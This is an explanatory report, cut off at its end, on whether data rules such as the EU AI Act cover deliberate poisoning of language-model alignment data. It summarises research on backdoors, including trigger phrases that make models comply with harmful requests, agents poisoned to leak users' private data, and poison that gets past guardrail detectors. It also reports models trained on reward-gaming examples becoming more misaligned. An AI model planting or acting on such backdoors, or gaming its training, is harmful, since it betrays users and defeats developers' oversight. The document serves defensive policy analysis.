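# Do training data rules cover the deliberate poisoning of AI alignment data?

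## How alignment data is made and how it can be poisoned

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, or word fragment. Developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of general text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens for its model Claude Opus 5. In post-training, developers use far smaller datasets to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. These datasets, called alignment data, consist of example answers, records of which answer a judge preferred, and the prompts and scoring rules for later rounds of training.

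Anyone who can alter alignment data can alter how the model behaves. Doing so deliberately is called data poisoning, and a careful attacker can do it without ordinary tests of the finished model detecting anything wrong. Lawmakers and standards bodies in the EU, China and elsewhere have written rules about training data. Whether those rules cover such poisoning depends on how companies make the data, who handles it along the way, and what a poisoned record looks like.

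### From text predictor to assistant

A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue from a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on example answers. They collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to predict that answer. Training usually scores only the model's predictions of the answer, not the prompt, so the model learns to imitate whatever the answers contain. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for the field in 2022, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

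Choosing the better of two answers is far easier than writing a good one, and preference data relies on this. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred one. The label is only relative, so a record is usable even if both answers are wrong. Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

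The older way to use these records is to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores have to fit the labels under a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If answer A scores 2 points higher, it should be preferred about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A false label therefore affects the main model indirectly, by distorting the reward model's scores.

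According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Each label directly pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring needs no labeller. In mathematics or programming, software checks whether the answer is right and the model trains on the result. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarises the training sequence by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, then preference training teaches taste, then automatic checks teach judgement. Where software can't check the answer, another model can grade it against a rubric, which is a checklist for that prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit,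 which makes "exactly five" a hard rule and clear writing a softer principle. These methods have no preference labels to flip, but the prompts, checking software and rubrics are files that can be edited, and an edit to one of them can change the score of every answer graded with it.

Leading developers repeat these stages many times and publish few of the details. A rule about "training data" could fail to cover any of these stages if its drafters were thinking only of the initial training on web text.

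### Who makes the data, and who could change it

Much of the human-supplied data comes from people outside the developer. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's account of an early web-browsing model, reports that ten freelancers from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data and 46 contractors from the labelling company Surge AI supplied about three quarters. The five busiest contractors produced around half of all the data. The annotators for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, came through another labelling company, Scale AI. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers from data work platforms who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

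Users also contribute data. According to the Opus 5 summary, Anthropic may train on feedback people send with the thumbs buttons, chats from users who allow it, and data from its own employees' use of internal models. Developers can also use public datasets such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 human comparisons. Models also increasingly generate the data. A developer can have a model pick the better of two answers using a written principle, a method Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI. According to Lambert, models have largely replaced people in writing example answers, but the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

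Outsiders can learn very little about where alignment data comes from. In the Opus 5 summary, Anthropic confirms that it obtained private datasets from third parties and describes them as covering "diverse domains and content types", but it names no supplier and does not separate alignment data from the other data it acquired. Open models are not much more transparent. Lambert writes that none has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it.

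People can tamper with alignment data at every hand-off. A worker can write a bad example answer or pick the worse answer in a comparison. A project manager at the data supplier can rewrite the labelling instructions, or swap records in a batch before delivery. An engineer at the developer can edit the merged file. Strangers can also upload a dataset to a public repository or rate answers as ordinary users. Where a model does the labelling, one changed line in its instructions could skew every record it produces.

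Researchers disagree somewhat about how much power to assume an attacker has. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the most realistic attacker is arguably a labeller who can change only the label in a record. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, attacked image generators and considered two other attackers. One inserts whole records with the labels already attached, and the other submits only the images and leaves the labelling to honest people. They acknowledge that their attack assumes access to the labelling workforce, and that they could not verify this assumption. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, observe that third parties often supply post-training data and that developers cannot always fully verify its integrity. This gives attackers an opportunity, but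 it is not evidence that anyone has taken it.

### Sabotage, mistakes and disagreement

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for the Israeli Institute for National Security Studies, defines data poisoning as intentionally manipulating or corrupting training data to subvert what the model learns. Tampering directly with the finished model's internal numbers is a separate attack called model poisoning, which a rule about data would not naturally cover.

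Some poisoners want a model that is worse at everything, while others want one specific distortion and no other visible change. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that flipped preference labels so that models wrote noticeably longer answers, with little damage to their behaviour on other prompts. A backdoor is even more selective, because the model behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input, and then does what the attacker wants.

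Attackers can poison alignment data in several ways. Label flipping changes a record's label but not its text, while injection adds invented records. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker subtly alters the content but every label remains correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

Honest preference data is noisy too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes the noise to difficult tasks, scarce experts and systematic differences between labellers. Lambert adds that labellers tend to share some biases, such as a liking for long answers, flattery or a good opening. None of this is poisoning, because nobody intends the result. Yet it may not be possible to tell the two apart from the data, because labellers who innocently favour length and a saboteur running RankPoison both produce a dataset in which long answers win too often.

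This overlap makes it harder to draft a rule. A developer can substantially reduce errors and bias by checking random samples and averages, because unintentional faults are either scattered through the data or common enough to show up in aggregate. But a saboteur can choose which records to alter so that the samples and averages still look normal.

Testing the finished model does not solve the problem either, because developers evaluate with clean prompts, and Hershkovitz explains that a well-designed attack preserves normal performance on those. To see the backdoor, testers would have to include the trigger, which they do not know. In one of Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, models just fine-tuned on poisoned examples complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that lacked it. The trigger was an ordinary English phrase that a real user might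 type.

Checking the people who make the records also has limits. Labelling platforms slip in questions with known answers and give each worker a trust score, but a worker who answers those questions honestly keeps a good score. Duan and colleagues argue that their poisoned image pairs pass such checks by design, because honest labellers prefer the image the attacker wants to win. But they think human audits and automatic filters would probably catch crude mislabelling. That is a fair point about the simplest attacks, though it assumes that a developer or supplier actually runs the audits.

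### Five hundred records in a hundred thousand

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal problem. A developer buys 100,000 preference pairs from a data contractor, one of whose workers has altered 500 of them, or 0.5%. In each altered record, the prompt makes a harmful request and contains a particular phrase, and the label marks the answer that complies as better than the answer that refuses. When a harmful request appears without the phrase, the refusal is marked as better. Because the phrase distinguishes the altered records, the model learns to comply when the phrase is present. The developer tests the model, sees normal refusals, and releases it. It discovers the tampering only after the release.

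This worker needs slightly more power than a labeller who can only flip verdicts, since somebody has to put the phrase into the prompt. A labeller could plausibly have that power. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the labeller converses with the model and then chooses between two answers, so the same person writes the prompt and picks the winner. One person could also plausibly alter 500 records. The five busiest *WebGPT* contractors supplied about a tenth of the data each, on average. In a set of 100,000 records, a worker with that share would supply 10,000, and the 500 altered records would be a twentieth of that worker's output.

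A spot check might not expose the poisoning. If the developer reviews 1,000 records at random, about five will be altered. If honest labellers get one record in twenty wrong, the sample will also contain about 50 ordinary mistakes. An alert reviewer might notice that five of the bad records share a phrase, but one in a hurry would correct the errors and move on, leaving about 495 altered records in the data.

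Whether 0.5% would be enough is debatable. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which that share planted backdoors through DPO. Sanderson and colleagues, who poisoned only the preference data, needed about 2% for complete success with DPO and had no success through a reward model even at 5%. The example therefore assumes an efficient attack on a developer that trains directly on preferences. Hershkovitz also cautions that such attacks remain largely theoretical in deployed language models. The example is plausible, but it does not describe a known incident.

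### Six questions for any rule

A law, code or standard on training data would help in this case only to the extent that it answers six questions well.

1. Does it reach post-training data? The 500 records were never part of the web text. A rule that stops at pre-training, or covers only very large datasets, would not touch them.

2. Does it require defence against deliberate manipulation? The purchased dataset could be accurate and representative by most measures, with 99.5% of its records untouched by the saboteur. A duty to check quality may be satisfied while the backdoor stays in.

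3. Is it binding and in force? A developer can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty, and a duty that starts next year does nothing about a model already on sale.

4. Must a discovery be reported? When the developer learns of the tampering, it is possible that nobody has yet used the phrase or come to harm. If the duty to report begins with actual damage, the developer may be free to retrain the model quietly, and other customers of the same supplier may never hear about it.

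5. Who is liable? The worker did it deliberately but probably cannot pay for much. The supplier sold the records, the developer trained on them, and some other company may have built the product through which the harm occurred.

6. Does anyone independent check the supplier? The developer receives finished records and may know little about who wrote them or who handled them before delivery. Its own review of the file cannot fully make up for that.

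## What poisoning experiments on post-training data have found

Researchers study data poisoning by altering part of a dataset, training their own model on it, and comparing the result with a model trained on the clean version. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Most of the models are small by commercial standards, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For anyone writing a rule, the useful results are how few poisoned records an attack needs and how many of them a careful developer could find.

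### How few records are enough

Early work measured poison as a share of the data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with two attacks on preference data. One attack altered 3% of the records to make the model mention a chosen company or political topic when the prompt contained a trigger. Averaged over four such topics, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. The other attack altered 5% of the records to make answers worse in one respect, and it damaged helpfulness far more than honesty. Without the trigger, the poisoned models usually scored within 2% of clean ones.

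Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. They found a roughly log-linear relationship, which means that each extra percentage point multiplies the effect instead of adding a fixed amount. For the model Llama 3 8B and the carmaker Tesla, their fitted curve is:

ln(share of answers naming Tesla) = 143.37 × (poisoned share of the data) − 7.41

By this formula, the model names Tesla in about 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.12% when the poisoned share is 0.5%, 4.5% when it is 3%, and 79% when it is 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model, but on their own curve a share of 0.5% has almost no effect. With the share fixed at 3%, changing the trigger phrase raised the same attack's success rate on the same model from under 6% to almost 97%.

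In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues planted a backdoor with much less poisoned data. They flipped labels in a set of 42,537 preference pairs and used DPO to train three models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the models' answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Flipping a carefully chosen 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) brought Llama 2's average score on triggered prompts to 3.4, the same as flipping 4% at random. Flipping a random 0.5% left the average at about 2.3, no higher than flipping a random 0.1%.

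However, the researchers chose the pairs by ranking them with a copy of the model under attack that they had already trained on the clean data. A contract labeller would not normally have access to such a copy, and the top-ranked pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models. The 0.5% attack also depended on repetition. It had hardly any effect after two passes over the data, and the average of 3.4 came after five. Attacks without a trigger needed far more poison, and poisoning a chosen 25% of the data did as much as poisoning a random 50%.

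*SAFER* reports the experiment closest in size to the hypothetical case's 500 altered records. It used reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 preference pairs. Flipping the 0.5% of pairs that most strongly taught safe behaviour lowered the smaller model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 83.1, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 86.9. Scores for ordinary chat held steady or rose slightly. Flipping the same number of pairs at random changed the safety scores by less than a point. The attack had no trigger, so a developer who ran the safety benchmark would have seen the drop. The scores are for the reward models, not for an assistant trained with them.

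*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* helps to explain why chosen flips do so much more than random ones. In a simplified form of DPO, each flipped label pushes the training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. Flips that push the same way add up, while random ones presumably tend to cancel out. Each push also has a maximum size, which gives a lower limit on the number of flips:

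flips needed ≥ (G − ε) / 2β

Here G measures how strongly the clean data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, and β is a setting in the training method. The same mathematics gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. A developer would have to know the attacker's target to calculate this guarantee, which limits its use to a regulator, who would probably want one. The proof covers only the simplified models, and the tests on real preference data used between 50 and 401 pairs.

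More recent work suggests that the number of poisoned records may be more informative than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

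This result concerns pre-training, but a smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to alignment data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example answers, some of which complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records, and increasing the clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. They did not test preference data. If the pattern holds there too, a developer who bought 200,000 records instead of 100,000 would halve the poisoned share but do little to weaken the effect of the 500 poisoned records.

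### Poison that works only in combination

Developers merge data from several sources and use it in several stages of training. Testing each piece separately can therefore give false reassurance.

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the example answers, the preference data, or both, in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When they poisoned only the example answers, clean preference training afterwards suppressed the attack. In the model they studied most closely, the attack success rate fell to zero even when they had altered 4% of the examples that taught refusal. But the backdoor was dormant, and a little more poison in the preference data could revive it. In the same model, altering 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a 92.8% success rate. Altering 1% of the preference data and 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22 records in a set of 24,500 example answers) gave 100%.

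The contrast was greater when training went through a reward model. Neither poisoned example answers nor poisoned preference data achieved much alone, but together they succeeded in all but the smallest model. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages also largely prevented the combined attack from working. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two independent attackers with different triggers, the later attacker's poison dominated. The combined attack therefore seems to need one person or group with access to both datasets, which is hard to get unless the developer buys both from the same supplier.

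Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. Their main experiment used lists of numbers with no visible sign of tampering. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 of these lists, all for a user called Michael. Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that did not. With that much clean data, the effect began at about 500 poisoned lists.

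Their proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. The name and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so training mostly links German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any link to German, and this leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. A simple statistical model reproduces the pattern:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

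L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, p is the number of poisoned records, n is the number of clean records, q measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other, and a and c are constants. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, the formula gives a strength of 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned records alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean records are added. The researchers treat the formula as a hypothesis because it does not explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data.

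Most of their experiments planted harmless quirks, but one involved misconduct. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on examples of a model gaming the criteria for a task, under a prompt that asked it to do so. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the mixture, 15.7% were misaligned. The evidence comes from small models and example answers, not preference data, and unrelated clean data usually produced a weaker effect or none. Still, it undermines the natural check of testing each purchased batch separately. A developer could train a test model on one supplier's batch, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that batch with clean data.

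Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that harmless-looking parts can also combine into an attack in the software around a finished model, though that attack involves no training data.

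### Training with automatic scoring

Sanderson and colleagues left reinforcement learning with automatic scoring out of their experiments because a fixed rule scores the answers, so there are no preference labels to flip.

Attackers also have routes besides the prompts and the scoring software. If the grader is a model trained on preference data, poisoned labels in that data can affect the main model through the grader. Sanderson and colleagues also cite a successful attack on a decentralised version of the method, in which untrusted computers generate the answers.

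A backdoor from an earlier stage can also survive. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using websites and software tools. They fine-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on recordings of completed tasks. In the poisoned recordings, the agent also sent the user's private details to an outsider when a trigger appeared. In a customer-service test with about 4,000 recordings, 100 poisoned ones led to a 97% attack success rate, 80 led to a 1% rate, and 40 led to no successful attacks.

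The researchers then took a model trained on data with 5% poisoned recordings and trained it further on 200 clean tasks with automatic scoring. Its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time. The score depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and the trigger never appeared in these tasks, so nothing in the training discouraged the leak.

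This looks inconsistent with the finding that clean preference training suppresses a backdoor. One likely reason is that Sanderson and colleagues used preference data about harmlessness, which directly opposes what their backdoor did, whereas the agents' clean tasks were unrelated to leaking data. Extra training on clean data may therefore help only if it covers the behaviour the attacker chose.

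Boisvert and colleagues also planted a backdoor without editing the dataset directly. They hid instructions in web pages that a stronger model visited while it was recording tasks. The model sometimes followed those instructions, and its recordings were used to train a smaller model. After training, the smaller model leaked data in 92% of tests that contained the hidden text, up from 41% before. A rule aimed at data suppliers would barely apply here, because the developer collected the recordings itself.

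### What detection methods catch

Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned recordings through four guardrail models, which are built to flag unsafe content. The table shows the share of poisoned recordings each model caught, followed in brackets by the share of clean recordings it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Web tasks, recordings altered directly | Customer service, recordings altered directly | Web tasks, instructions hidden in pages | Customer service, instructions hidden in a tool |
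|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0% (0.9%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.9%) |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 69.3% (0%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0% (0.2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

Every guardrail caught less than 8% of the directly altered recordings, and the one that caught the most flagged clean recordings more often than poisoned ones. AprielGuard had by far the best result, catching 69% of the recordings poisoned with hidden instructions, but these are easier to recognise as an attack. Even then, more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned recordings would have stayed in the data. In the same kind of web task, 225 directly altered recordings had been enough to produce the first signs of a backdoor.

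Another detector looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's internal numbers. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and 100% of clean web tasks, so its alarm is almost useless. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to calibration data that did not match the tasks. Better-matched data might reduce them.

The evidence for preference data is more limited. *SAFER* describes a filter that uses interpretable patterns inside the reward model to score how far each pair supports safe behaviour. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more brought no further gain. The dataset contained ordinary errors but no deliberate poison, so the result shows only that filtering can reduce noise. The filter might also find many of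 the 500 altered records, since a pair that marks compliance with a harmful request as the better answer should score low, but *SAFER* reports no test of this.

Testing the finished model can also miss poisoning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. The trigger made the models more likely to express a negative view of AI without being asked, yet their scores on the regular benchmark improved. The attack was only partly effective, because the models learned to rate the poisoned answers highly more readily than they learned to write such answers.

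Even a tester who has found the poisoned records may not know every input that sets off the behaviour. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for those years. It also fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in the training data.

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage. The attacker has to commit to the poisoned records first, and the developer can examine both the data and the trained model afterwards, though this helps only if the developer has kept the data.

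### How realistic the threat is

These experiments may overstate the danger. Leading commercial models are far larger than the ones in the experiments, and their developers put them through more rounds of training, some of which may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their pre-training backdoors did not persist through post-training, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that works from start to finish.

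Where researchers compared sizes, bigger models were often no harder to poison. The same 250 documents worked in models with 0.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the customer-service test, Boisvert and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the data made the attack succeed 47% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% of the time in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others. Nobody can extend these results to the largest models with confidence, but they give little reason to think that size alone protects a model.

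A more serious objection is that most of the experiments assume the attacker can edit the dataset. Pathmanathan and colleagues call backdoors "less practical" if they need a labeller to add text to prompts, although their own backdoor experiments do this. Souly and colleagues write that an attacker could infiltrate a developer's contractors, but that researchers have studied this less than tampering with the public web.

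Attacks that need the fewest preference records also tend to need the most inside knowledge. Experiments with DPO suggest that an attacker without such knowledge would have to alter about 2% to 5% of the data, or 2,000 to 5,000 records in a set of 100,000 pairs. A worker who supplied a tenth of the set would have to falsify at least a fifth of their own output, which ordinary checks on workers would be much more likely to detect. The hypothetical case, with its 500 records, is therefore near the end of the range that favours the attacker.

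Confirmed cases of poisoning in a deployed model's alignment data are hard to find, and Hershkovitz's view that such attacks remain largely theoretical still fits the evidence. The lack of cases is difficult to interpret, since a successful backdoor stays hidden and a developer who found one would have little incentive to publicise it. The experiments show that a few hundred records can be enough for an attack to work under favourable conditions, but not how often anyone will try. This evidence probably justifies cheap precautions, such as keeping the data and recording who changed it, but it supports expensive ones less strongly.

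### What this means for thresholds, samples and quality checks

A legal limit on the percentage of corrupt records would not reliably prevent poisoning. A 1% limit, for example, would allow the 500 altered records, which made up 0.5% of the dataset. In a dataset of a million records they would make up 0.05%, and might still be about as effective. A limit on the number of corrupt records would be more sensible but also unreliable, because the number needed for an attack to work changed with the task, the trigger and the training method. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, it also depended on which clean data the developer added.

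Random sampling estimates a dataset's error rate, which 500 deliberate errors hardly change. Finding the sabotage usually means searching the whole dataset for what the bad entries have in common, using a record of who made each entry.

Poisoned data could even do better on general quality checks. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned were better at their ordinary tasks than the same models before fine-tuning, so a developer comparing the two would have released the poisoned version. A legal duty to use accurate, relevant and representative data would probably lead developers to run this kind of comparison. A duty to guard against sabotage would also have to cover the merged dataset as well as each delivery, require tests after each stage of training, and make developers keep the data long enough to search it when someone discovers a trigger.

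## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Others are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. The provider must make sure the system meets the requirements. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

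Two of the requirements are relevant to poisoned data. Article 10 covers data quality but does not mention sabotage. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists data poisoning among the attacks a provider may have to defend against. Neither applies until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. This definition is broad enough to include example answers and preference data, since both change those parameters. It probably also includes the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Scoring rubrics and checking software are harder to classify because they are closer to instructions than to data, though editing them can do just as much damage.

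The EU amended the article in July 2026. In the current text, which the AI Act Service Desk publishes as the European Commission's *Article 10*, paragraph 2 requires data governance practices that suit the system's purpose. Those practices have to address, among other things:

- how the provider collected the data and where it came from
- preparation steps such as annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation
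- biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, with measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them
- gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to fix them

Paragraph 3 adds that the data must suit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people and situations the system will deal with. The data must also, "to the best extent possible", be complete and "free of errors". A provider may meet these quality standards for each dataset separately or for several combined, so it could merge the purchased records into a much larger set and assess only the combined set.

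Article 10 mentions labelling but not tampering, manipulation or poisoning. Until it was amended in July 2026, it also contained some security rules. The old paragraph 5, reproduced in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), let providers use sensitive personal data to correct bias if they strictly controlled and documented access. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a. The controls were there to protect people's privacy, not the model. Still, a provider could argue that lawmakers who wanted access controls on training data wrote them in explicitly, and did so only for sensitive data.

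Article 10 also works best for data that a provider finishes collecting before it sells the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the article's measures as largely *ex ante* (taken before deployment) and argues that the article presumes a finite dataset. A developer that keeps retraining on users' ratings has no such dataset, and someone could poison those ratings months after the original review.

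### Whether a poisoned label is an "error"

In the hypothetical case, the labelling instructions presumably required workers to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and 500 labels prefer the harmful answer instead. These are errors in the ordinary sense of the word, and Article 10 does not limit errors to honest ones. *Recital 67*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the standard to "the labels". Recitals are not strictly binding, but they help to interpret the articles. On this reading, a wrong label is an error regardless of the worker's motive.

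Article 15 supports a narrower meaning of "errors". Article 15(4) requires resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", while Article 15(5) deals with attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the first as covering unintentional causes and the second as covering deliberate ones. If "errors" means accidents in Article 15, a provider could argue that it means the same in Article 10. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), a catalogue of the risks behind the high-risk requirements, similarly lists inaccurate labels under Article 10 and data poisoning under Article 15(5). The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because Article 15(4) is about faults in a system and its surroundings, and the same word can have a wider meaning when it describes data.

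It is also hard to judge whether preference data contains errors. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) discusses a draft of the Act that required data to be free of errors, without qualification. It points out that nobody can tell whether a dataset is error-free without knowing the correct answers, and many preference records have no correct answer. If a saboteur consistently prefers the longer of two acceptable answers, as in the RankPoison attack, each label is defensible even though the overall pattern is false. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct by design. Neither attack clearly puts an "error" in any single record.

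The final text softened the demand by adding "to the best extent possible", which helps providers more than it hinders saboteurs. Suppose honest labellers get one record in twenty wrong. The purchased dataset then contains almost 5,000 honest mistakes as well as the 500 sabotaged labels, an error rate of about 5.5%. If clearer instructions to labellers halved the honest mistakes, the rate would fall to about 3% and the provider could show a real improvement in quality, even though all 500 sabotaged labels would remain.

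An obviously false label is probably an error under Article 10, even if someone wrote it deliberately. The provider should therefore correct such labels when it finds them. But this reading is of limited use to a regulator, because it does not require the provider to search for a saboteur and does not cover subtler attacks.

### Whether tracing the data's origin includes checking its integrity

Article 10's reference to the origin of data may be another way to cover tampering. A provider could read it narrowly and record only that it bought 100,000 preference pairs from a certain contractor on a certain date. That record would be accurate, but it would be the same whether or not one of the contractor's workers had altered 500 pairs. The record would help against poisoning only if it showed who made each entry and who changed it afterwards.

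Recital 67 gives some support to a stricter reading, because it allows providers to comply by hiring outside firms that offer certified services, including verification of "data set integrity". In security work, protecting integrity usually means preventing or detecting unauthorised changes, so good data governance would seem to include an integrity check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly states that compliance with Article 10 typically involves access controls and accountability procedures.

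Both pieces of support are weaker than they look. Hiring an outside firm is optional, and "integrity" can also mean just that data is accurate and complete, which Article 10 already requires. The access controls in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* come from data protection practice. They apply most clearly to datasets that contain personal data, and a preference record about how to answer a dangerous question may contain none.

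A stronger argument relies on the duty to identify shortcomings that prevent compliance with "this Regulation", meaning the whole Act, not only Article 10. Poisoned data can prevent a system from meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. A provider that never considers whether someone has tampered with its data has arguably failed to look for a relevant shortcoming. This reading would make an integrity check part of data governance without stretching the word "error". Providers could reply that Article 15 already covers attacks under its own, more flexible standard.

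### How Article 15 deals with data poisoning

Article 15(5), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on "pre-trained components used in training" ("model poisoning").

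Article 10 leaves open whether a malicious label counts as an error, but a provider does not have to decide that before defending against one under Article 15(5). Article 15(5) also covers clean-label attacks, because it applies to attempts to manipulate the dataset whether or not each record is accurate.

It is less clear whether the paragraph covers insiders. The contractor's worker is a third party to the developer, but the contractor authorised the worker to write labels, though arguably not false ones. An engineer who edits the merged file at the developer's own office is harder to describe as a third party. The sentence about data poisoning does not repeat the words "unauthorised third parties", so a regulator could apply it to any attack on the dataset, but a provider could equally argue that the opening words govern the whole paragraph. This gap is important for alignment data because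 the people paid to make the data are often best placed to poison it.

Another weakness Nolte and colleagues identify is that Article 15(4), on accidental faults, requires "technical and organisational measures", whereas Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Signed files and access logs are technical, but some of the most practical defences against a dishonest labeller are organisational, such as vetting labellers, having a second person approve changes and limiting how much of a dataset one worker can supply. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether cybersecurity includes such measures anyway, as it explicitly does in other EU security laws.

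Article 10's data-quality rules require a provider to have some process for governing its data, but that process need not address attackers. The security rules in Article 15(5) do require the provider to consider attackers, though they leave it more room to decide that a particular defence is unnecessary.

### What "where appropriate" leaves open

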